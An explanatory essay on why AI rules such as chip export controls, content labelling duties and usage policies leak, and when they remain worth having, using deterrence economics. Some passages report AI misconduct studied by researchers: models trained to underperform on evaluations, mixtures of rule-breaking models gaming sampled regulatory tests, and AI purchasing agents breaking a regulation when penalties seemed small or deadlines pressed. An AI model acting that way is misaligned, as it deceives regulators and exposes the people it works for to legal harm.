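# AI rules that will be evaded, and when they are still worth having

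## What does it mean for a rule to leak, and what should it be compared with?

A rule leaks when it is in force and some of the people it binds will predictably break it or get round it. Most laws leak. Drivers speed and taxpayers understate their income, yet legislatures keep speed limits and income taxes. Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) also leak in their own ways. Smugglers can carry advanced chips across a border, a screenshot strips away the data that marks an image file as AI-made, and a user banned by one AI company can open an account with another. Whether a leaky rule is worth having also depends on who the violators are, how much harm each of them does, and what would have happened without the rule. The gaps alone therefore don't show that a proposed AI rule is pointless, as its opponents often conclude, or that it is better than nothing, as its supporters often answer.

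### Three kinds of leaking rule

The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these controls and has widened them in steps since October 2022. They apply to anyone who exports a covered chip or passes it on abroad, and they usually require a licence. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed one even for a customer outside China if that customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS imposes civil penalties, and federal prosecutors bring criminal cases. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was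 $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also bar a violator from the export trade, which makes it unlawful for anyone else to do export business with that violator.

Labelling rules require companies to disclose that AI made a piece of content. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on sale ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Labelling duties also apply to deployers, who use AI systems in their work (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach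 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

The California Legislature's narrower *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) binds makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026 they have had to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. Large platforms and camera makers get their own duties in 2027 and 2028. Only the state attorney general and other public lawyers can sue, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to National Law Review. A single breach that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company with that many users.

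Usage policies are private rules. An AI company lists what its customers may not do with its models, typically including malware, fraud and weapons, and anyone who opens an account accepts those terms. The company enforces them itself by using software to screen requests and having staff review some suspicious accounts. It usually responds to violations by refusing the request, issuing a warning or closing the account. The policy carries no fine, though the company could sue a customer for breach of contract, and a user whose conduct is a crime can still be prosecuted. In practice, the company can enforce the policy only where it can see how its models are used. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with the hardware can run it privately.

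### Evasion and avoidance

People can evade a rule or avoid it, and the two call for different remedies. Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, as when an exporter names a false buyer on a customs form. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that the rule, as worded, does not apply. A regulator can answer evasion with more inspectors or heavier penalties, but avoidance breaks no rule, so the regulator has to redraft the rule instead. Avoidance also doesn't show up in the usual statistics. The compliance rate, meaning the share of covered acts or actors that obey a rule, can be 100% even when everyone who matters has moved outside the rule's coverage.

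Chip rental is a clear case. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Chinese companies use the internet to rent chips that they could not buy without a licence. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. Such rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, so nobody had to hide them.

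Six months later BIS issued a new rule, which it presented as a way to stop companies circumventing the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that, to the supplier's knowledge, will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cut-off as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, scores about 15,800, so the cut-off is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips are far above it. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The new rule also leaves a gap, because a customer who can manage with 700 H100s can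 still rent them freely. BIS does count linked data centres together, to stop customers avoiding the cut-off by spreading their work over several sites.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a transaction was avoidance or a breach. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the previous administration had issued in January. That seemed to create an opening for subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported on whether they had used it to get Blackwell chips without the required licences. BIS answered that the licence requirement had been in place since 2023. If so, any unlicensed purchases were breaches, though a seller who relied on the announcement might honestly have thought them lawful.

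Some legal scholars call this border zone "avoision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, searched the EU AI Act for openings of this kind, much as a security tester attacks a computer system. They counted a manoeuvre only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent and made economic sense. They cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs, while the heaviest fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to avoid the requirements while staying within the Act's wording.

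Their catalogue ranges from complete escape to partial relief. A firm escapes completely if its product falls outside the Act's scope. For instance, it might place a human between the model and the person affected, then argue that a model that only advises is not an autonomous AI system. People tend to over-rely on such advice, so the risk may hardly change. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers likewise switched to radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that the rules did not cover.

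A firm that cannot avoid being covered by the Act may try to qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research and much open-source AI, so a firm might describe commercial development as research, or release a model as "open" while withholding its documentation. Japan similarly used a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

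Firms that are clearly covered by a rule can still aim for a category with fewer duties. The developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. But a developer can train a large model and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under this threshold and has nearly the same abilities.

Most of this was prediction. The Act was new, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of it, so they relied on precedents from other fields. Courts may close some of the loopholes. For example, a judge who interprets the Act by its purpose could hold that having a human rubber-stamp a model's output doesn't change how the Act applies. Yew and colleagues also count training a model to underperform on evaluations as avoidance, which fits their own test badly. They compare it to the devices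 Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, but those devices were illegal, and hiding a model's abilities from a regulator looks much more like evasion. Some avoidance also serves the rule's purpose, as when a developer gets under the computing threshold by building a model that really is less dangerous.

### Who gets past a rule

People and organizations differ greatly in what it takes to make them obey a rule, but three groups are enough for most purposes. Rule-followers obey once they know the rule. Examples are a cloud company with a compliance department and an ordinary user who ticks the "made with AI" box when the app prompts them. Opportunists obey if breaking the rule is difficult or risky, like a chip reseller who ships to anyone while nobody checks but stops when the bank starts asking questions. Determined evaders, such as a government buying chips for its military or a criminal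 group whose business depends on the forbidden use, will try to break the rule even when doing so is very difficult or risky.

The groups describe how someone treats one particular rule, so a firm may follow the chip controls scrupulously and ignore labelling. Rule-followers also commit some breaches because they misread rules or never hear of them, and clearer drafting is the cure. Penalties work mainly on opportunists. In June 2026 a BIS enforcement official complained that fines for export violations were too small to deter bad actors or build a culture of compliance in companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Larger fines would probably deter the resellers more than the military buyers behind them.

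### Compared with what?

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happens with it and the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. The baseline is easy to confuse with what happened before the rule. If Chinese companies buy fewer American chips after a new control, some of the drop may be due to the Chinese government, which has required its technology companies to use more domestic chips, as Tan points out. A platform that starts to label AI content after a law takes effect may have been about to do so anyway.

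People also make the mistake of comparing rules with perfection. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) named and criticized this "nirvana approach", in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds a gap, and concludes that the existing one is inefficient. His particular target was the economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz recommended comparing arrangements that could really exist. He still accepted using an ideal as a standard, provided that the analyst measures every practical option against it and picks the one that falls least short, as a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) shows.

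Rejecting a real rule that leaks because an ideal one would do better is an example of the "nirvana fallacy". Smugglers will still get chips under any chip control that anyone could write. Pointing this out is an objection only if the critic shows that another available option, including having no rule, would do better.

Supporters of rules can make the opposite error of assuming that any rule is better than none. Demsetz's argument applies to them too, and arguably applied to them first, since he was writing about economists who find a flaw in a market and assume that government action will fix it. An advocate who compares the untidy world without a rule to one in which everyone obeys it is making the same comparison with nirvana. Real rules cost money to enforce and burden the people who obey them, and some make matters worse.

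The nirvana approach is an easy mistake to make. Cole's *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) argues that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights is a perfect example, because he analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several.

The debate about chip rental shows how many things a fair comparison has to include. A restriction would deny computing power to Chinese companies, but Tan warns that data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips, that China might retaliate, and that American intelligence agencies would lose information about foreigners that they can legally collect from US cloud providers. Legislators could also choose between restricting every foreign customer, restricting only Chinese ones, and checking customers' identities only above a certain amount of computing power. Each version leaks differently and has different drawbacks.

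### Why the compliance rate is not the benefit

Suppose 1,000 people would each commit a harmful act if no rule forbade it. Of these, 700 are rule-followers, 250 are opportunists and 50 are determined evaders. A new rule stops 90% of the rule-followers, half of the opportunists and none of the determined evaders. It prevents 630 + 125 = 755 acts, and 245 still happen. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same calculation applies to any rule that works best on the people least determined to break it.

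How much good the rule does depends on how much harm each breach causes. If every breach adds the same amount, as may be roughly true of AI-generated spam, harm is proportional to the number of breaches and the rule prevents 75.5% of it. But determined evaders often do more damage than other people, which may be why they are determined. If each of them does 100 times the harm of anyone else, the total without the rule is 950 + (50 × 100) = 5,950 units. The rule still prevents 755 units, or about 13%. In general, if a determined evader does *k* times the harm of the others, the rule prevents 755 / (950 + 50*k*) of the total.

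| Harm done by a determined evader, relative to others | Total harm without the rule | Share the rule prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 75.5% |
| 10 | 1,450 | 52% |
| 100 | 5,950 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 1.5% |

The compliance rate among these 1,000 people is 75.5% in every row. A regulator would probably report a higher rate, because the rule also covers people who never wanted to commit the act. Including 9,000 of them would raise compliance to 97.55%, but 90 of those percentage points would be there without any rule.

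The table can also help decide where to spend an enforcement budget. In the row where *k* is 100, catching five of the 50 determined evaders in time prevents 500 units of harm, while stopping all 125 remaining opportunists prevents 125.

Harm is relative when it depends on one side's share or lead, which is how most defenders of the chip controls see it. Suppose each of the 1,000 acts delivers one batch of chips to a rival country that makes 500 batches itself, while the country that wrote the rule has 3,000. Without the rule, the rival ends up with 1,500 batches and the lead is two to one. With the rule, the rival has 745 and the lead is about four to one, even though 245 forbidden batches got through. A relative measure also has to count the rival's response. If the rule spurs the rival to make 755 more batches at home, the gain disappears. Tan reports that one argument against restricting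 chip rental is that it could push Beijing to speed up its own chip production.

Harm has a threshold when one breach is enough to cause it. If a single determined evader can cause a disaster, for instance by using an AI model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen, the rule in the example prevents 755 acts but none of the harm, because it stops none of the 50 determined evaders. Stopping 49 of them would not help, because the remaining one could still cause the disaster.

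That verdict assumes that every determined evader will succeed. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 acts, whoever commits it, has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is then 63% without the rule and 22% with it, even though no determined evader obeys the rule. Now suppose that only the determined evaders have the skill to cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-50 chance of doing so. The probability is 64% with or without the rule. For this kind of harm, a rule helps only if it stops some people who could have caused the disaster.

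For some rules, a breach does little harm until it reaches a certain size. According to Tan, INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced AI model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's deal was more than six times as large. A chip control can therefore leak to many small buyers with little harm, but fail if the same number of chips reaches one buyer who can use them together.

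## What does a small chance of being punished achieve?

Opportunists obey a rule if they expect to lose too much by breaking it. The standard account of how they decide comes from the economist Gary Becker, first published in 1968 and reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have ordinary motives but differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

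Let *Y* be what the offender gains, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value the person puts on a sum of money. The offence is then worth

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. Such a person breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. Similarly, in Heyes (1998), a firm complies if complying costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection.

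### A reseller's choice

Suppose a reseller can sell a batch of chips to an ordinary customer for $2 million, and a buyer who cannot get a licence offers $3 million. The reseller makes an extra $1 million by breaking the rule. The maximum civil penalty for a deal of this size is twice the value of the transaction, or $6 million. The prices and detection probabilities here are hypothetical, and BIS can fine less than the maximum.

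| Detection probability | Expected penalty | Gain minus expected penalty | Penalty that would cancel the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | $4 million |
| 15% | $0.9 million | $0.1 million | $6.7 million |
| 10% | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $20 million |

At a 25% chance of detection the reseller should turn the buyer down, and at 5% the offer is very attractive. The break-even chance is one in six for a batch of any size, because the premium and the maximum fine both grow with the batch. It depends on the premium as a share of the price. A 5% chance of detection cancels a premium of a tenth of the price, but the buyer in the example is offering a third.

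Very small deals are an exception, since the maximum fine is never below $374,474. A courier who makes an extra $15,000 on a single chip would lose money on average if the chance of paying that fine were above 4%. But probably few couriers expect to pay it, and the model depends on what people expect.

A small chance of punishment deters people who would gain little from breaking the rule. Suppose 100 resellers are offered forbidden deals, with gains spread evenly from zero to $2 million, and each faces a $6 million penalty if caught. A 25% chance of detection makes the expected penalty $1.5 million, which deters the 75 resellers who would gain less than that. A 5% chance makes it $300,000, which deters 15. Weak enforcement doesn't stop a buyer who is willing to pay resellers more, and if the number of inspectors stays the same, each reseller's risk falls as more of them break the rule.

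Punishment can also go beyond fines. Becker expressed prison in money by adding lost earnings to the value a person places on lost freedom. A reseller who would give up $20 million to stay out of prison should refuse the deal even at a 5% chance of punishment. A company that depends on exports may fear being banned from exporting more than any fine.

### Why not just raise the penalty?

A 5% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected cost as a 25% chance of losing $4 million, but the state needs fewer investigators for the first. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish those caught enormously. He thought the savings on police and courts helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

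One obstacle is that people can lose only what they have. If the reseller in the example works through a company with $500,000 in the bank, a fine of $20 million costs the company $500,000, and at 5% the expected penalty is $25,000. Smugglers can deliberately limit their losses by setting up a new company for each deal. Legislatures also cap fines, and many US states limit the penalty for breaking an environmental regulation, for instance to $5,000 a day (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*).

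Price-fixing presents the same difficulty. Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright argued that fines on companies cannot go high enough to deter it, and wanted to punish individuals more, above all by barring them from similar jobs, according to Joseph Harrington's *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions* (Harrington, 2010). Prison works even on people who have no money, but it requires guards and buildings. Becker favoured fines where they work because they only transfer money.

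Penalties also need to increase with the size of the offence. If the penalty for selling one forbidden server is already ruinous, a reseller who has sold one has no reason to stop before the thousandth. Economists call the incentive to stop at the smaller offence marginal deterrence, and the usual reference is George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974). This incentive matters a good deal for chips, because a few diverted servers do little harm but a large cluster may do a lot.

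Finally, harsh penalties can make conviction less likely. Becker credits the economist Evsey Domar with the point that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive. If a legislature triples the reseller's penalty to $18 million and the chance of conviction drops from 15% to 4% as a result, the expected penalty falls from $900,000 to $720,000.

Evidence about ordinary crime also favours catching more people over punishing them more harshly. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment. Early estimates he cited for seven serious crimes across US states were usually consistent with this. In 2013 the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed several decades of later research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more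 than the severity of the punishment.

The finding that more certain punishment deters better than harsher punishment is hard to reconcile with Becker's model. A 5% chance of losing $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $10 million carry the same average loss, but anyone who dislikes risk should find the second easier to bear because the worst case is milder. If the second deters more, then on Becker's assumptions offenders must enjoy taking risks. A simpler explanation may be that people tempted to break a rule think about whether someone will notice and give little thought to what a court might do years later. Either way, the finding comes from crimes that already carry prison terms, so it gives no reason to think that frequent detection would deter anyone if the fine were trivial.

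### Firms that obey although inspections are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms seemed to obey environmental rules more than this arithmetic predicts. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalties when it did were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still complied much of the time.

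Harrington's answer was that a regulator can inspect past violators more often. In his model, firms start in a group that the regulator seldom inspects. If an inspector catches a firm breaking the rule, the firm moves to a second group, with frequent inspections and larger fines. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the first. This gives firms a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine, because complying helps them stay out of the second group or leave it.

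Cason and Gangadharan ran this scheme as a game with 114 students at Purdue University, for real money. In the lightly watched group, a player had a 20% chance of being inspected each round, and the fine for violating was 50. In the closely watched group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. In one version, complying cost 200 per round. The expected fine in the closely watched group was 150, less than the cost of complying, so a player who considered only the current round would violate.

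But a player in that group who complied had a 50% chance of being inspected and, after passing, a 90% chance of release, which makes 45% overall. Cason and Gangadharan's formulas imply that being in the lightly watched group was worth about 277 more over the rest of the game. After allowing for the chance that the game would end first, the chance of release was therefore worth about 112 to a compliant player, more than twice the extra 50 that complying cost. If the chance of release after passing an inspection fell from 90% to 10%, violating every time would be the better choice under the same formulas.

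The scheme increases compliance without more inspections, though by less than the puzzle seems to need. By the same figures, perfectly calculating players would always violate in the lightly watched group and always comply in the closely watched one. They would spend about 31% of their time in the closely watched group, so overall compliance would be about 31%. The regulator would inspect about 29% of players per round. If it inspected everyone at that rate and always charged violators 300, the expected fine would be about 88 and nobody would pay 200 to comply.

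The students behaved roughly as predicted, but the difference between close and light watch was smaller. In this version, 63% complied under close watch, where the model predicts 100%, and 11% under light watch, where it predicts none. In another laboratory experiment with a similar set-up, the figures were 75% and 12%. Violations rose gradually as complying became more expensive or release less likely, rather than jumping at the point where the model predicts a switch.

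Evidence from real firms is more limited because regulators don't know what uninspected firms were doing. Cason and Gangadharan describe two field studies that fit Harrington's account. American pulp and paper mills caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for the next one or two quarters. Inspections at Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations only slightly. According to Gray and Shadbegian (2005), studies of American steel mills, paper mills and factories generally find that enforcement has some effect.

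Other economists doubt either the explanation or the puzzle. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result depends on assuming that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different mechanism, in which the agency tolerates breaches in some areas in return for better behaviour in others. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, looked at Norwegian records that seemed to show the same puzzle, with less than one inspection a year and few fines. Once they separated minor violations from serious ones, the puzzle mostly disappeared. Minor violations were common, and regulators were lax about them. Serious violations were rarer, and firms had good reason to expect harsh punishment for them. This is what Becker's model predicts. Heyes adds that true compliance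 rates are probably lower than the official ones.

So Harrington's scheme probably explains part of why firms obey, and it is still useful as advice to a regulator with few inspectors. The scheme depends on the regulator recognizing repeat violators. BIS could watch an exporter with a past breach more closely, and an AI company could do the same with an account it has already warned. A smuggler with a new shell company, or a user with a new email address, goes back to the lightly watched group.

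Records also help deter cheating. In a laboratory study that Cason and Gangadharan describe, a tax inspector who caught a cheat audited either that person's next few returns or their earlier ones. People were more honest when the inspector checked earlier returns, because those facing only future audits could cheat until caught and then behave for a while. A factory's past emissions leave little to check, but export paperwork and an AI company's usage logs can survive for years.

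### Who else knows?

The chance of being caught depends on who holds the information as well as on the number of inspectors. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best evidence, a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the others. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

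The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. The overall evasion rate was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

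The study's results mostly suggest that people who pay their taxes are unable to cheat rather than unwilling to. If Danes were simply honest, evasion would not depend much on who reported the income. In Becker's terms, the chance of an audit may be small, but the chance of being caught reporting a false salary is close to 100%, because the tax authority can compare the return with the employer's report. That comparison is what deters cheating, and a computer can make it for every taxpayer.

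AI rules can use third-party reporting where the forbidden act has to pass through someone who keeps records. An exporter's statement about where chips are going is self-reported. If the data centre named as the destination separately confirmed the serial numbers it received, BIS would have two accounts to compare. An uploader who ticks a box to label a video as AI-made is also self-reporting. If the company whose model made the video embeds a mark in it, that mark is a third party's report, although it can be removed.

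A duty on third parties to report works only if they have no reason to lie. An employer usually wants to report the wages it pays, because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. A front company owned by the smuggler will confirm any serial number. Reports from small employers who pay in cash are unreliable for the same reason, so a reporting duty probably works best on large firms with many staff and their own auditors.

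Regulators of AI models often have no third party to ask. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the expected-gain calculation to this case. In its model, a company pays a fee to enter the market, and its licence earns it more or less depending on how its system does in tests. The regulator can't look inside the system and tests only a sample of answers, so a system that fails on one sample may pass on another. Companies that break the rules will stay out only if, on average, they cannot earn back the fee.

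Singh and colleagues show that a company can also exploit the test by mixing two models that both break the rules. Suppose the rule requires 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, and the other does the reverse. Each fails alone, but a service that sends each question to one of the two at random scores 82.5% for both groups and passes. Whether this is evasion depends on the rule's purpose, since each group does get 82.5% accuracy on average. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator who forbids such mixing will also shut out some honest companies. This problem goes away only when every mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule. AI rules are often checklists of separate requirements, which usually lack this property.

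### When a small penalty backfires

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which a small penalty did harm. In Becker's model such a penalty may do little, but it can't do harm. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

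| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late parents per week, centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Late parents per week, centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might exclude their child. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. As the paper's title suggests, parents may instead have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

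The numbers are small, and the result surprised enough people that Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study with changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. This time, Rubinstein could phone the managers to check. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness again rose with the fine, and that it rose further when the fine ended, unlike in the first study. The increase was largest among families who had already often been late.

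Teachers in the Haifa study recorded every late arrival, so late parents were always caught. The result therefore reflects a small fine and doesn't show what a small chance of being caught does. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a very large fine would have worked. The design of a fine matters too. A French city that fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres got the opposite result after a year. It had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort.

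Something similar can happen with AI agents, which companies increasingly use to make purchases. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up 12 language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. They told each model to watch costs and said that a state regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The strictest wording of the regulation required buying from suppliers with an environmental management certificate. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

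Okamoto and colleagues varied how firmly the prompt stated the rule and what it said about enforcement. Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" one with $4,800 or a "likely" one with $7,200. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so with the smallest fine a breach pays on average unless an audit is certain. With the largest fine, it pays only if the chance of an audit is below one in three. Across all the combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

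When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, most of the models complied every time. Becker's model would predict the opposite, since the expected penalty was zero. When the prompt added the small fine, compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when enforcement was strong. Mentioning a weak penalty seems to have led these models to break the rule when it was to their advantage.

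The effect was not universal, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Five of the 12 models stayed at 100% with the small fine. Four others fell by 4 to 12 points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 attempts. The small fine lowered the rate for more models when the prompt described the regulation without commanding anything. With that wording, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell from 93% to 40% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 60% to 8%.

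With the neutral wording and a small fine, telling the models that the regulator had fined a similar company raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini, even though the fine and the odds of an audit had not changed. Reports that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though clearly in only two models. Publicizing the few cases a regulator wins may therefore increase compliance more than the fines themselves would suggest, at least if those who hear of them behave like these models.

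Other pressures affected compliance more than the fine did. Under the neutral wording with weak enforcement, a user's mention of an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, unless the prompt also contained an explicit order to obey the law whatever users asked. This was a simulation in which no model stood to lose anything, and the instruction to save money encouraged the breach. But a company could easily give a real purchasing agent the same instructions. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the penalty figures out of the prompt for models that react to them as Gemini and Gemma did, and to state the rule as a command for models that depend on its wording, such as Grok.

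## When can limited enforcement tip a whole group into obeying?

A person's chance of being punished, which Becker's model takes as given, depends partly on what everyone else does. An agency with a fixed number of investigators can pursue almost every breach when breaches are rare but only a few when they are common, so each violation makes the rule slightly safer for the next person to break. The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping" in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), and compared offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a crowd. Compliance with the same rule, under the same penalty and budget, can therefore settle at a high or low level, depending on how many people were breaking the rule at the start.

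### Five cases a year

In the earlier example, 100 resellers are offered forbidden chip deals, with gains spread evenly up to $2 million and a $6 million penalty. Suppose the agency knows who broke the rule but has the staff to complete only five cases a year, which it picks at random, and resellers judge this year's risk by last year's. If all 100 break the rule, each runs a 5% risk of being penalized, which deters only 15 of them. The next year, the agency spreads its five cases over 85 violators, so the risk rises only to 5.9%. Two or three more resellers comply, and the number of violators soon settles at about 82.

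If only 15 resellers break the rule, the same five cases give each of them a one-in-three risk. The expected penalty is then $2 million, as much as any of them could gain, and the next year nobody breaks the rule.

| Violators this year | Risk of punishment for each | Expected penalty | Violators next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% | $0.30 million | 85 |
| 82 | 6.1% | $0.37 million | 82 |
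| 50 | 10% | $0.60 million | 70 |
| 25 | 20% | $1.20 million | 40 |
| 20 | 25% | $1.50 million | 25 |
| 18 | 28% | $1.67 million | 17 |
| 15 | 33% | $2.00 million | 0 |

The tipping point is just above 18 violators. Starting from 20, the number climbs to 25, then 40, and ends at 82. Starting from 18, it falls to zero within three years. Both end states sustain themselves, but the agency imposes $30 million in penalties every year when there are 82 violators and nothing when there are none.

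If the agency completes *K* cases and there are *V* violators, the number of violators next year is 100 − 300*K*/*V*. The number stays the same when *V*² − 100*V* + 300*K* = 0, which for *K* = 5 gives about 82 or 18 violators. The equation has no solution once *K* exceeds 8⅓. Eight cases a year would therefore leave about 60 resellers breaking the rule indefinitely, while nine would eventually stop all of them. Bringing more cases each year can also reduce the total number of penalties. Starting from 82 violators, nine cases a year would stop everyone in nine years with 81 penalties, while twenty a year would take two years and 40 penalties.

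After that, the agency can move most of its staff elsewhere, but it needs to keep a reserve. If it could bring only one case a year, four resellers breaking the rule in the same year would be enough to make violations climb again.

These resellers are all opportunists. If 20 of the 100 were determined evaders, they alone would overwhelm an agency that can bring only five cases a year, and the low-violation state would disappear. The agency would need to bring seven cases a year, permanently, to keep the other 80 obeying. A minority whom no penalty deters can therefore stop a rule from working on everyone else, unless the agency finds another way to deal with them.

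### Concentrate, warn and move on

Kleiman's example is a car park where a thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in spaces meant for shoppers. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 10% chance of a ticket and an expected cost of $3, so nobody has a reason to pay. Three more ticket-writers would raise the expected cost to $12 and eventually clear the spaces. But the city could also keep just one and have him start at the front every day. The 100 drivers nearest the front would then be sure to get a ticket, so they would stop parking there. The ticket-writer would reach further back each time, until he had covered the whole car park.

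Kleiman and Beau Kilmer turned this into a formal model in 2009. In their abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they argued that because punishment is scarce and costly, the best strategy deters people with as little of it as possible. Kleiman gave the simplest version in a blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob each choose between complying, which costs $10, and violating, which carries a $15 penalty. The authority can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the authority announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too, and nobody pays a penalty. This works with any number of people, as long as they know the order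 of punishment and believe it.

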